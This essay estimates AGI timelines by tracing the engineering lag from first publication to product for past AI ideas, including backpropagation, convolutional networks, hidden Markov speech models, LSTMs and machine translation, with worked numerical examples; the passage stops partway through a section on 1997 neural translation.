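# How long AI ideas have taken to become working technology

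## The question and how the delay is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Forecasters disagree about when anyone will build one. Part of the disagreement is about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Some researchers expect companies to reach AGI by making these models larger and training them better. Others think AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough, meaning a new idea about how to build or train a system rather than a larger or better tuned version of an existing one. If so, its date depends on how long people take to find the idea and then turn it into a working system.

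AI research goes back to the 1950s, and many ideas from its papers have since become products. Their histories are the natural evidence for estimating how long the next idea might take, but two people can read the same history and reach estimates decades apart.

### The argument for long timelines

In outline the argument has four steps:

1. LLMs will not become AGI however far companies scale them, so at least one necessary idea is missing.
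2. Ideas of that size arrive rarely.
3. Past ideas took years or decades to get from publication to a product.
4. AGI is therefore a long way off, because the engineering can only start once the search has ended.

Yarrow Bouchard takes this view in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bouchard argues that even if somebody found the successor to LLMs soon, it would be extremely unlikely to get from conception to a working AGI within seven years. Bouchard bases this claim on an impression of the field's pace rather than a count of past cases.

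How often new ideas arrive depends on which ideas are counted. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, rejects the argument but lists the main advances that led to current LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design inside most current LLMs) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason in written steps in 2024. The gap between 1967 and 2010 is 43 years, and the later gaps are seven, five and two years. The shorter gaps are weak evidence that ideas now arrive more often, because a list drawn up in 2026 will tend to include recent ideas that later writers would leave out.

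Alexander himself objects that the size of the missing idea matters. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning but not LLMs. If so, they could use most of the field's current tools. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else, which would use fewer of those tools.

### The reply from computing power

Critics usually accept that an idea is missing but dispute the claim that engineering is slow. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but Alexander writes that "most of that time was spent scaling up, and we've already scaled up". On this view, older ideas went unused until computers were fast enough to run them at a useful size. Those computers now exist, so a company that believed in a new idea could quickly devote enough computing power to it to train a model the size of a human brain.

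Three things must be true for this to work. First, computing power must have been the main cause of earlier delays, rather than data, software or scepticism. Alexander asserts this for one case without measuring it. Second, the new idea must run well on the machines companies already own. Engineers have spent years fitting hardware and software to LLMs, and a method with a different pattern of arithmetic might gain little from either. Finally, somebody must be willing to lend the machines. Alexander weakens the argument a little here by predicting that companies will not risk money on other paradigms (families of methods that share a basic design) while LLMs keep improving with scale. A good idea could then be delayed because no company will back it, even if enough computing power exists, although Alexander thinks a stall in LLM progress would end that delay within months.

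Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes much further in *Foom & Doom 1*. He agrees that AGI needs an undiscovered idea, which he expects to resemble the learning algorithm of the human cortex, and he guesses that one graphics chip from a gaming computer could train it. Once such a system did anything impressive, he thinks reaching superintelligence (an AI much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains) might take 0 to 30 person-years of work. The cortex is good evidence that such a powerful learning algorithm can exist, but much weaker evidence about how fast engineers would get one working, and Byrnes presents the figures as guesses. He still puts AGI "probably 5–25 years" away. By his numbers, most of that time would be spent finding the idea and getting it to do something impressive.

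### Discovery wait, engineering lag and adoption

Byrnes can combine almost no engineering with a wait of up to 25 years because these are separate quantities, and arguments about timelines often run them together. The discovery wait is the time until somebody finds an idea that AGI needs. The engineering lag is the time from the first publication of an idea to a product in regular use that depends on it. Adoption is the spread of the finished product among users. With W for the discovery wait and L for the engineering lag, the time to AGI is

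T = W + L

The delay measured here excludes the time people take to adopt a technology once it works. Adoption time affects how soon AGI would change an economy, but slow uptake in offices is not evidence that engineers were slow to make the technology work.

The sum is more complicated when more than one idea is missing. If researchers can look for two ideas at once, W is the length of the longer search. If one idea makes sense only to people who have seen the other working, the searches happen one after the other, with part of an engineering lag between them.

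History is a better guide to L, the engineering lag, than to W, the discovery wait. Documents usually record when an engineering lag started and ended, but a discovery wait has no clear start. Nobody in 2005 knew that the field needed the transformer, so nobody can say how long the wait for it was. Historians can count the years between landmark ideas, but those gaps don't measure W. W may even be zero already, because the missing idea may be in a paper that few people have read. In that case, only engineering remains.

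Economists have long divided technical change into similar stages. In *Invention Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, Godin (2013) dates their first sequences from invention to spread among users to the late 1940s and early 1950s, with the earliest sketch of the idea coming before that. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, applies such a sequence to AI. He measures methods such as the LLM by standard tests, products such as AI code editors by studies of how much they help users, early use by surveys, and people's later adaptation to the technology by economic indicators.

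In practice, development and adoption overlap. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now needs to learn by doing, so slow adoption also holds back the technology itself. If he is right, some of the engineering can only happen after release, so a launch date marks the start of regular use but not the end of development.

### Neural networks, training and computing power

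A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells and arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights determine what the network does, and they are set by training rather than by hand. The training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, changes the weights slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this for up to trillions of examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image network, whose early layers may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Deep learning is the training of networks with many such layers. The transformer is one design for these networks. Its "attention" mechanism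 makes the most relevant parts of the input count more, such as the words that matter most to a sentence's meaning.

All of this is arithmetic, and researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). A single addition or multiplication is 1 FLOP. Multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total counts as 2 FLOP under the convention in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026). FLOP measure an amount of work, while FLOP per second measure speed; *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares them to a stock and a flow. A machine that performs a quadrillion operations a second (one petaFLOP per second) completes 86,400 petaFLOP in a day.

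A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel. Engineers first designed GPUs for computer graphics, but GPUs are now the usual hardware for neural networks, because each layer of a network also requires many small sums that do not depend on one another.

A rule of thumb gives the training compute of an LLM, meaning the total arithmetic that its training takes:

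C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the weights and similar numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. Each token requires about 2 FLOP per parameter to pass through the network, one multiplication and one addition, and about 4 more when the program works backwards to calculate how to change each weight. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the rule, counting only the parameters that the model activates for each token. It gives the peak speed of one NVIDIA B300, a current GPU, as 2,250 trillion operations a second, and reports that the main training run reached a steady 21% of that peak.

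Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One B300 chip running at 21% of its peak speed would need about 400 years, and 10,000 of them would need about 15 days. If the chips were a thousand times slower, the same 10,000 would need about 40 years. On the slower chips, an idea that works only at that scale would look the same as an idea that does not work. The reply from computing power is about this situation.

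Researchers compare new methods with old ones using benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed set of tasks and usually a numerical score. A high score does not guarantee a useful product. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results often seem to overstate a system's practical value because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work.

### Five milestones

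A lag means little until somebody states where it starts and where it ends. Five milestones, dated in every case, make the histories comparable.

| Milestone | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| First statement | Somebody publishes the idea in enough detail for others to try it |
| First working demonstration | A system that uses the idea does what its inventors claimed, on a problem of any size |
| First win over rivals | The idea beats the best other methods on a benchmark or task that specialists care about |
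| First product | People outside the research team regularly use something that depends on the idea |
| Mass use | A large share of the people or firms who could use the product do so |

The discovery wait ends when the idea is first stated. The engineering lag runs from then to the first product, and adoption runs from the first product to mass use. The demonstration and the win over rivals usually fall within the engineering lag and help to explain it. Years without any demonstration suggest that the idea was incomplete. A long gap between a small demonstration and a win over rivals could mean that computing power was short, though a shortage of data would look much the same. A delay between the win and the product suggests problems with cost or reliability, or the work of building something usable around a model. That work can be considerable. Bengio and colleagues, for example, distinguish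 GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software.

Mass use is the least precisely defined of these dates. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. Narayanan cites a figure of 40% of American adults using generative AI, along with an estimate that this use covers only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The technology has therefore reached mass use in the United States if we count users, but has barely begun to if we count hours.

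Fixed milestones also reveal mismatched comparisons. Byrnes counts his 0 to 30 person-years from when a new approach first does something impressive, which is at or after the first working demonstration, so his figure cannot be compared with a lag that starts at the first statement of the idea. Person-years also measure labour rather than elapsed time, since thirty people can do thirty person-years of work in one year.

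### One product, four lags

The measured delay depends heavily on the starting date, as ChatGPT shows. On Alexander's dates, its public release in 2022 came five years after the transformer, 12 after modern deep learning, 55 after the network with several layers, and roughly 70 after the first neural networks. ChatGPT depends on all four ideas, so each figure is valid. Which one is the best precedent for AGI depends on what AGI still needs. If it needs a new design within deep learning, the transformer's five years is the closest match. If it needs something as basic as the neural network once was, the longer figures are more apt, at least if decades of waiting for faster computers could happen again.

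The gaps between ideas have the same problem. Alexander's 2017 entry is the date the transformer was first described, but his 2022 and 2024 entries are the dates of products. Researchers had described training on human feedback by 2017 and prompting a model to reason in written steps by 2022. If every idea is dated by its first description, the gaps after 2010 are seven, zero and five years instead of seven, five and two, so they no longer shrink steadily.

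## Backpropagation and convolutional networks, 1970 to 2012

The longest gap in Alexander's list of advances is the 43 years between the multilayer network and modern deep learning. Researchers found backpropagation and the convolutional network, two of the field's basic ideas, during that gap. Backpropagation is the method that trains almost every current neural network, and the convolutional network is a design suited to images. A working system combined them in 1989, and banks were using a descendant of it by 1998. Most of the field adopted the combination only after a network now known as AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

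### How backpropagation works

To train a network, a program must calculate how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Backpropagation does this for every weight in one backward sweep through the network. It uses the chain rule from calculus: if a affects b, and b affects c, the rate at which a affects c is the product of the two rates.

Take a network with two weights in a row. The input x is 2, the first weight w₁ is 0.5, the second weight w₂ is 3, and the desired output is 1. The forward pass calculates the hidden unit h, the output y and the error E:

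- h = w₁ × x = 0.5 × 2 = 1
- y = w₂ × h = 3 × 1 = 3
- E = ½ × (y − 1)² = ½ × 2² = 2

The backward pass starts at the error and works towards the input:

1. Raising y changes the error at a rate of y − 1 = 2.
2. Raising w₂ changes y at a rate of h = 1, so it changes the error at a rate of 2 × 1 = 2.
3. Raising h changes y at a rate of w₂ = 3, so it changes the error at a rate of 2 × 3 = 6.
4. Raising w₁ changes h at a rate of x = 2, so it changes the error at a rate of 6 × 2 = 12.

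Both rates are positive, so both weights should fall. Subtracting one hundredth of each rate gives w₁ = 0.38 and w₂ = 2.98. The output drops to about 2.26, and the error drops from 2 to 0.80.

Each hidden unit in a useful network also passes its total through a nonlinear function, because without one, several layers could do no more than a single layer. The function's slope at that total is one more factor in the chain.

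Backpropagation saves computation by reusing the result of each step in the next. A cruder method would change one weight slightly, rerun the network, and repeat for every other weight, which takes n + 1 runs for n weights. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe, who observed in 1982 that calculating the derivatives carefully usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as running the function alone, however many variables it has. Backpropagation needs more memory, however, because the program must keep the intermediate values until the backward pass uses them.

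### From Linnainmaa to Rumelhart

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described this backward calculation in his 1970 master's thesis, while studying rounding errors. A computer rounds off at every step of a long calculation, and he wanted to know how much each small error changed the final result. Mathematically, this is the same as asking how much each weight changes a network's error. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes the thesis as apparently the first explicit description of the efficient method, but notes that Linnainmaa did not mention neural networks. He also did not promote the method as a way to calculate gradients (the rates in the example above) with little computation. He published some of the results in English only in 1976, and according to Griewank they drew little response until the late 1980s.

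The 1970 starting date is approximate. Control engineers had much of the mathematics in the early 1960s, and Griewank credits Ostrowski, who modelled chemical processes, with using the method about five years before Linnainmaa. In 1980 Bert Speelpenning wrote the first program that applied it automatically to ordinary computer code, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015).

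Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, developed backpropagation with neural networks in mind. The essay *backstory of backpropagation*, which draws heavily on interviews with the inventors, dates his version to about 1971 and describes his attempts to publish it. His thesis committee first doubted that the method would work and later called it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher, declined to support him because biologists held that a neuron outputs either 0 or 1. Werbos needed smoother units because the chain rule requires a useful slope, which a jump from 0 to 1 doesn't provide. He got his doctorate in 1974 by using the method to fit a model of nationalism and political assimilation. A 1978 paper mentioned the technique but omitted the appendix explaining it because of page limits.

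According to the essay, Werbos was the true originator of backpropagation. Schmidhuber disagrees in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. He argues that Werbos's 1974 thesis lacked Linnainmaa's efficient form of the method, and that Werbos first applied backpropagation to neural networks in a 1982 paper. If he is right, the idea was first stated for neural networks about eight years after the thesis.

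David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, rediscovered the method in 1982 without knowing of either man. His colleague Geoffrey Hinton told him it would fail, partly because it would get stuck in local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves, even though much better settings exist. Hinton preferred Boltzmann machines, networks whose units switch on and off at random, and spent more than a year trying to make them work well before returning to backpropagation. None of his students would program it, so he did it himself in a weekend.

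*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a short paper in *Nature*, showed that hidden units could learn useful features that nobody had specified. One network learned to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical, using just two hidden units. Another learned facts about two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, such as who was whose aunt. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it got the other four right. Some of its hidden units had come to represent a person's generation or branch of the family, although the input gave each person only a separate unit. The paper credited David Parker and Yann LeCun with independent variants of the method but did not cite Linnainmaa or Werbos. In an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton later agreed that many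 people had invented the algorithm earlier, and described his own contribution as showing that it learned these representations.

Faster computers explain only part of the 16-year gap between Linnainmaa's thesis and the *Nature* paper. Schmidhuber's *Critique* points out that computers of 1986 were 10,000 times faster per dollar than those of the 1960s. But the test networks were tiny. The family-tree network had about 630 weights and trained for 1,500 sweeps through 100 examples. At six operations per weight per example, that is roughly 600 million operations. The IBM 7094 in Copenhagen, which Helsinki researchers used for heavy jobs, performed roughly 100,000 operations a second, so it could have finished one run in under two hours. Machine time was scarce, and finding good settings takes many runs, so experiments would have been expensive but possible. Much of the delay occurred because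 people who knew about the method didn't think it was worth trying.

### Convolution and weight sharing

In an ordinary layer, each unit has a separate weight for every input. An image of 16 × 16 pixels has 256 inputs, so a layer of 144 units needs 36,864 weights. A network that learned to spot a vertical stroke in one corner would have to learn to spot it again in every other part of the image.

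A convolutional layer uses a small grid of weights, called a filter, which might be 5 × 5. The program lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it and adds up the 25 products. Then it moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats. The filter fits into the image in 12 × 12 positions, so the layer still produces 144 numbers, but it has only 25 weights. A filter can detect edges. In one dimension, for example, sliding the filter (−1, +1) along the row 0 0 0 1 1 1 gives 0 0 1 0 0, and the single 1 marks the edge.

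Using the same weights at every position is called weight sharing, and it requires only a small change to backpropagation. The program calculates the error's rate of change for each position as if the weights were separate, combines these rates, and changes the shared weight once. Rumelhart and colleagues had already described this method for networks that run in a loop. In practice, convolutional layers contain many filters, and they are often followed by pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring outputs so that the exact position of a feature matters less.

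In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described simple and complex cells in the visual cortex, and the layout of convolutional networks came from this work. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) identifies these cells as the inspiration for later deep networks. Simple cells respond to an edge in a particular place, while complex cells tolerate small shifts. The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in his neocognitron of 1980, which alternated layers of the two kinds and shared weights across positions. It recognised simple digit patterns even when they were shifted or distorted. Its layers learned patterns that appeared often. Fukushima did not use backpropagation, so nothing adjusted the early layers to reduce errors in the final answer.

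### Digits and bank cheques

LeCun joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1988, where colleagues were already working on recognizing handwritten postcodes. In *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, Denker, Gardner and colleagues (1988) combined a neural network with classical techniques. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) relied much more on learning. They constrained the network's layout to suit images and trained it with backpropagation on digits from US mail.

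In another 1989 paper, the group described a closely related but smaller network, with only about 1,000 units and input images of 16 × 16 pixels. Karpathy retrained this smaller network on a modern laptop for his essay *Deep Neural Nets*, where he calls it the earliest real-world application he knows of for a network trained end to end with backpropagation. Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters* lists 7,291 training images, 2,007 test images and a 95% success rate for the group's work that year. For the network in *Handwritten Digit Recognition*, LeCun and colleagues report a 1% error rate after the system rejected about 9% of the digits. Much of the difference in accuracy probably comes from rejecting the digits the network was least sure about. Rejection made the system useful despite its errors, because a clerk could read the rejected digits.

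LeCun's group called its later networks LeNet and built them into a machine for reading bank cheques. A cheque reader has to find the amount, split it into characters, recognise each one and choose the most plausible total. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) trained these stages together to get the amount right. They reported record accuracy on business and personal cheques, and the system was in commercial use, reading several million cheques a day.

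The engineering lag from the 1989 network was therefore at most nine years, on 1990s computers. The task helped because the amount line of a check has few kinds of character, the images are small, and banks have a strong reason to pay for automation. Neural networks had already succeeded in this product before 2012, the date sometimes given for their success.

### Why the field turned to other methods

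The cheque reader did not persuade most researchers that the same method would work on harder problems. Backpropagation was slow, and they still worried about local minima. Minsky said in a 1991 interview that backpropagation typically took 100,000 repetitions and could not learn anything difficult. Rumelhart and colleagues had reported in 1986 that their networks rarely got stuck in poor local minima, and that adding a few connections usually fixed the problem. But their evidence came from very small networks, so it was reasonable to doubt that this would hold for large ones.

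Researchers had little theoretical reason to add layers, because mathematicians proved in 1989 that a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function. Additional layers also brought no improvement in practice, according to *Data-Driven and Theory-Guided Pseudo-Spectral Seismic Imaging Using Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2025). One cause was the S-shaped curve commonly used to compute each unit's output, whose slope is never more than a quarter. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by that slope at every layer, so after ten layers the slopes alone shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its size, and the early layers hardly learn.

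Rival methods avoided these problems. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes, and its training can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum. In computer vision, researchers designed features by hand, such as summaries of the edge directions around selected points, and trained a support vector machine or another simple classifier on them. *backstory of backpropagation* notes that Rumelhart had done the same in the early 1980s, designing better inputs for a model of English past tenses so that it didn't need a hidden layer.

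Small datasets also made the advantages of neural networks hard to see. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced AlexNet, that labelled image datasets had until recently held only tens of thousands of pictures, which was enough for existing methods to do simple tasks quite well. Large convolutional networks would have been more useful on large collections of detailed photographs, but those collections didn't exist, and training on them would have taken too much computation to be practical.

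### What changed by 2012

The training images came from ImageNet, whose makers collected over 15 million images from the web and paid people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label them in about 22,000 categories. An annual contest began in 2010 with a subset of 1,000 categories and 1.2 million training images, about 165 times as many as were used to train the 1989 digit reader. The main measure was the top-5 error rate, the share of images for which the correct label is not among a program's five best guesses.

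AlexNet had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, with 60 million parameters and 650,000 units. The first layer passed 96 filters, each 11 × 11 pixels across three colour channels, over an image of 224 × 224 pixels. The last layer gave a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on two NVIDIA GTX 580 graphics cards. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they put half of the filters on each and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Training made about 90 passes through the images and took five to six days. A mid-1990s workstation running 100 million operations a second would have needed more than a century. Krizhevsky also had to write fast convolution code for the cards, and the team released that code publicly.

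They replaced the S-shaped curve with rectified linear units, which output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The slope is 1 for any positive total, so the backward signal does not shrink at active units. In a test, a smaller network reached a 25% training error six times faster with these units than with S-shaped ones. The team credited the units to a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Hinton, although Fukushima's neocognitron had already used the same function.

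Dropout reduced overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. During training, the program switched off each unit in two of the layers with a probability of one half, so no unit could depend on particular other units. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but the network overfitted substantially without it. The team also trained on random crops and mirror images of the photographs, which multiplied the number of distinct, though very similar, examples by 2,048.

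In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the entry by Krizhevsky and colleagues had a top-5 error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the full ImageNet collection. A single network trained only on the contest images scored 18.2%, so most of the lead did not depend on averaging or extra data. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected further gains simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

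### The five milestones

The same combination of ideas reached two markets at very different times.

| Milestone | Digits and cheques | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First statement | 1970 for backpropagation, 1980 for the convolutional design | The same |
| First working demonstration of the two together | 1989 | 1989, on digits |
| First win over rivals | By 1998 | 2012 |
| First product | By 1998 | 2013 |
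| Mass use | Several million cheques a day by 1998, share of all cheques unclear | Mid-2010s |

The 2013 product is Google's photo search, which let people find their own untagged pictures by typing what was in them. The stage from first statement to demonstration took 19 years counting from Linnainmaa, or nine counting from Fukushima. A commercial cheque reader came at most nine years after the 1989 demonstration. AlexNet's win on photographs came 23 years after it, and a product followed within a year. The full engineering lag is at most 28 years for cheques and 43 for photographs if measured from 1970, or at most nine and 24 if measured from 1989.

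The 23 years before AlexNet were partly a search for ideas, as well as a wait for machines and data. A team in 1989 with AlexNet's GPUs and images would have had backpropagation, convolution and, if they had read Fukushima closely, rectified units. They would still have needed a way to reduce overfitting, and dropout, which AlexNet used for this, was new in 2012. Dropout is a much smaller idea than backpropagation, though, and more labelled images might have worked instead.

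## Speech recognition and machine translation

Speech recognition and machine translation each changed method twice. Researchers first wrote rules by hand, then estimated probabilities from recordings and translated texts, and later trained neural networks. Each field therefore has two engineering lags. By the second change, both fields had users, data and agreed tests, so the second lags better reflect the situation of a company that finds a new idea today.

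### Hidden Markov models

People say the same word at different speeds, so a recogniser can't simply compare a recording with a stored copy. A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats a word as a chain of sounds that the program cannot observe directly. In each short slice of time, the speaker either stays on the current sound or moves to the next, with probabilities that depend only on the current sound. The current sound also determines how likely each possible slice of audio is.

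Take the word "no", with the sounds N and O, and suppose that every slice of audio is either a hum or an open vowel. N produces a hum with probability 0.8 and an open vowel with probability 0.2. For O the figures are 0.1 and 0.9. After a slice of N, the next slice is equally likely to be N or O, while O continues until the word ends. If the recording is a hum followed by two open vowels, two sequences could have produced it:

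- N, N, O: 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.2) × (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.036
- N, O, O: 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.9) × (1 × 0.9) = 0.324

The total, 0.36, is the model's probability that a person saying "no" would produce this recording. The program repeats the calculation for the other words it knows. Real systems describe each slice with a list of measurements, and for decades they used Gaussian mixtures (sums of bell curves) to turn those measurements into probabilities.

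The noisy-channel formula then chooses between whole sentences. It treats the sound A as a garbled version of the intended words W:

P(W | A) = P(W) × P(A | W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate, so the program looks for the words with the highest P(W) × P(A | W). The HMM supplies P(A | W), and a language model supplies P(W), usually from counts of which words follow which. "Two tickets" and "too tickets" sound identical, so the program chooses "two tickets" because its P(W) is higher.

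The training program sets these probabilities automatically. It starts with a guess, calculates how likely each possible matching of sounds to slices is, re-estimates the probabilities from the matchings weighted by their likelihood, and repeats.

### From IBM to dictation software

The mathematician Leonard Baum and his colleagues in Princeton had developed the theory of hidden Markov models (HMMs) by the early 1970s. James Baker, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, and Fred Jelinek's group at IBM applied it to speech in the middle of that decade. Most other laboratories ignored it for another ten years, and accounts differ about why. *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010) attributes the delay to poor communication, since a few laboratories understood HMMs well but the method spread only after researchers published it widely in the mid-1980s. John Makhoul, who worked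 on HMMs at the company BBN, blames weak computers and scarce digital data. He also recalls linguists dismissing the method as "dumb engineering".

Funding was also short. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared speech recognition to schemes for turning water into gasoline. Koch and Peterson argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) that his criticism largely halted American funding for speech and language research from 1970 to 1986, apart from one programme in the early 1970s.

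Funding returned through a contest that Allen Sears, a manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, proposed in 1985. Programs would transcribe recordings their designers had never heard. The team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, BBN's hidden Markov model (HMM) narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon. Five more teams entered the next year, and the HMM won decisively. The two contests settled a decade-long argument over which approach was better, although faster computers had also strengthened the case for HMMs by then.

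Computing power limited the products as well. *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* (2013) attributes the small vocabularies of most 1980s systems to the computers of the time, and dates reasonably accurate unrestricted dictation to the mid-1990s. IBM was ahead of most groups: according to *Phoneme-Based Persian Speech Recognition* (2019), Jelinek's mid-1980s system recognised more than 20,000 words, and in 1996 IBM released MedSpeak, the first software for continuous speech. Baker's company, Dragon Systems, had sold a dictation program since 1990, but users had to pause after every word until its successor, NaturallySpeaking, came out in 1997. Engineering thus took about 15 years from the mid-1970s to produce a usable product, and just over 20 to produce one that accepted normal speech.

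### Neural networks in speech

Around 1990 Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan built hybrid systems in which a neural network replaced the Gaussian mixtures and estimated which sound each slice of audio contained, while an HMM still handled the order of the sounds. *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) treats these as the first attempts at the method that took over the field from 2012. The early networks usually had a single hidden layer, and their advantage was too small to displace a method that engineers had spent years refining.

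In 2009 Hinton's students in Toronto used neural networks with several hidden layers and beat Gaussian mixtures on a small standard test. Microsoft researchers then tried a deep network on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. With 309 hours of training speech, the deep network cut this rate from 27.4% to 18.5% in 2011. A system with Gaussian mixtures needed about 2,000 hours, more than six times as much, to reach nearly the same rate.

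By 2012, Google was using a deep network in speech recognition on Android phones. The error rate on Google's own voice-input test fell from 16.0% to 12.3%. This was about 22 years after the first hybrids and three years after the Toronto result. The product changed little for users because the network replaced one component of an existing service.

### Long short-term memory

These deep networks took only a short window of sound as input. A recurrent network can use a longer history, because it reads a sequence one step at a time and passes a list of numbers from each step to the next. As in deep networks with S-shaped units, the error signal shrinks as it passes back through the steps, so the network learns little from inputs early in a long sequence.

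Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a solution, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), in 1997. It keeps a memory cell c and controls it with gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that the network calculates at each step. In the later standard form, the rules are:

- c(now) = f × c(before) + i × new content
- output = o × c(now)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory the cell keeps, the input gate i sets how much new content enters, and the output gate o sets how much the rest of the network receives. If f is 0.99, the cell keeps 37% of a stored value after 100 steps, but if f is 0.5, it keeps less than a billionth after 30. The error signal travelling back through the cell shrinks at the same rate, so a network that holds f near 1 can learn from inputs many steps back. The 1997 version had no forget gate. Schmidhuber's group added it around 2000.

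Google moved its voice search to LSTMs in 2015, and *Speech Recognition Transformers* (2024) also dates the success of LSTMs in speech to the mid-2010s. That was about 18 years after LSTMs were introduced, and the idea had changed little since 2000.

### Statistical translation

The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that computers could translate by statistics, but he gave no method that anyone could implement. Jelinek's group at IBM supplied one in *A Statistical Approach to French/English Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988), again using the noisy-channel formula. To translate a French sentence F, the program treats F as a garbled version of an English sentence E and looks for the E with the highest P(E) × P(F | E). The translation model P(F | E) mainly helps choose the words, and the language model P(E) helps order them.

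A language model alone can do much of this work. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990) describes a test in which the words of 38 short English sentences were shuffled and a speech recogniser's language model was used to restore their order. It recovered 24 sentences exactly and arranged eight more in a different order that kept the meaning.

For the translation model, the researchers took about three million sentence pairs from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in English and French. Nobody had marked which French word came from which English one, so the researchers adapted the training procedure from speech recognition. The model's translations closely reflected parliamentary usage. It gave "bravo" a probability of 0.992 as the translation of "hear", because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!"

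In a test with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, the system produced reasonable translations of 48% of 73 sentences. Correcting all the output took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 to type the translations from scratch. The sentences were easy and the vocabulary was tiny, so the system was a demonstration rather than a rival to professional translation. Brown and colleagues attributed the 40-year wait for Weaver's idea to weak computers and a lack of machine-readable text, and noted that computers had become 100,000 times faster since 1950.

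"A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation" (1990) lists several weaknesses in its model, such as its inability to treat "to go" as one unit that produces the French "aller". Researchers later built phrase-based systems that translated short sequences of words together, and Google launched a statistical translation service in 2006. A smaller company, Language Weaver, was selling statistical translation a few years earlier, so the lag from 1988 was at most 18 years.

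### Neural translation in 1997 and 2014

Two Spanish groups tried neural translation in 1997. *Recursive hetero-Associative memories for translation*, by Forcada and Ñeco, proposed using one network to encode a sentence and another to decode it. In *Machine Translation using Neural Networks and Finite-State Models*, Castaño, Casacuberta and Vidal trained a simple recurrent network to translate descriptions of coloured shapes, such as "a medium light square and a light circle touch a circle". The task used about 30 words in each language. After 500 examples, their Spanish-to-English network translated 87% of new sentences perfectly, compared with 19% for the best rival method. On a harder version of the task, the network reached 98% after 3,000 examples.

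The network learned from less data than its rival but needed days or weeks of training instead of minutes. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) attributes the abandonment of neural translation to a lack of computing power and a shortage of translated text. One of Google's 2016 models took about six days to train on 96 GPUs. Even if those chips ran at a tenth of their peak speed, a mid-1990s workstation would have needed several thousand years for the same training. The 1997 groups could not find out how their method behaved on real text.

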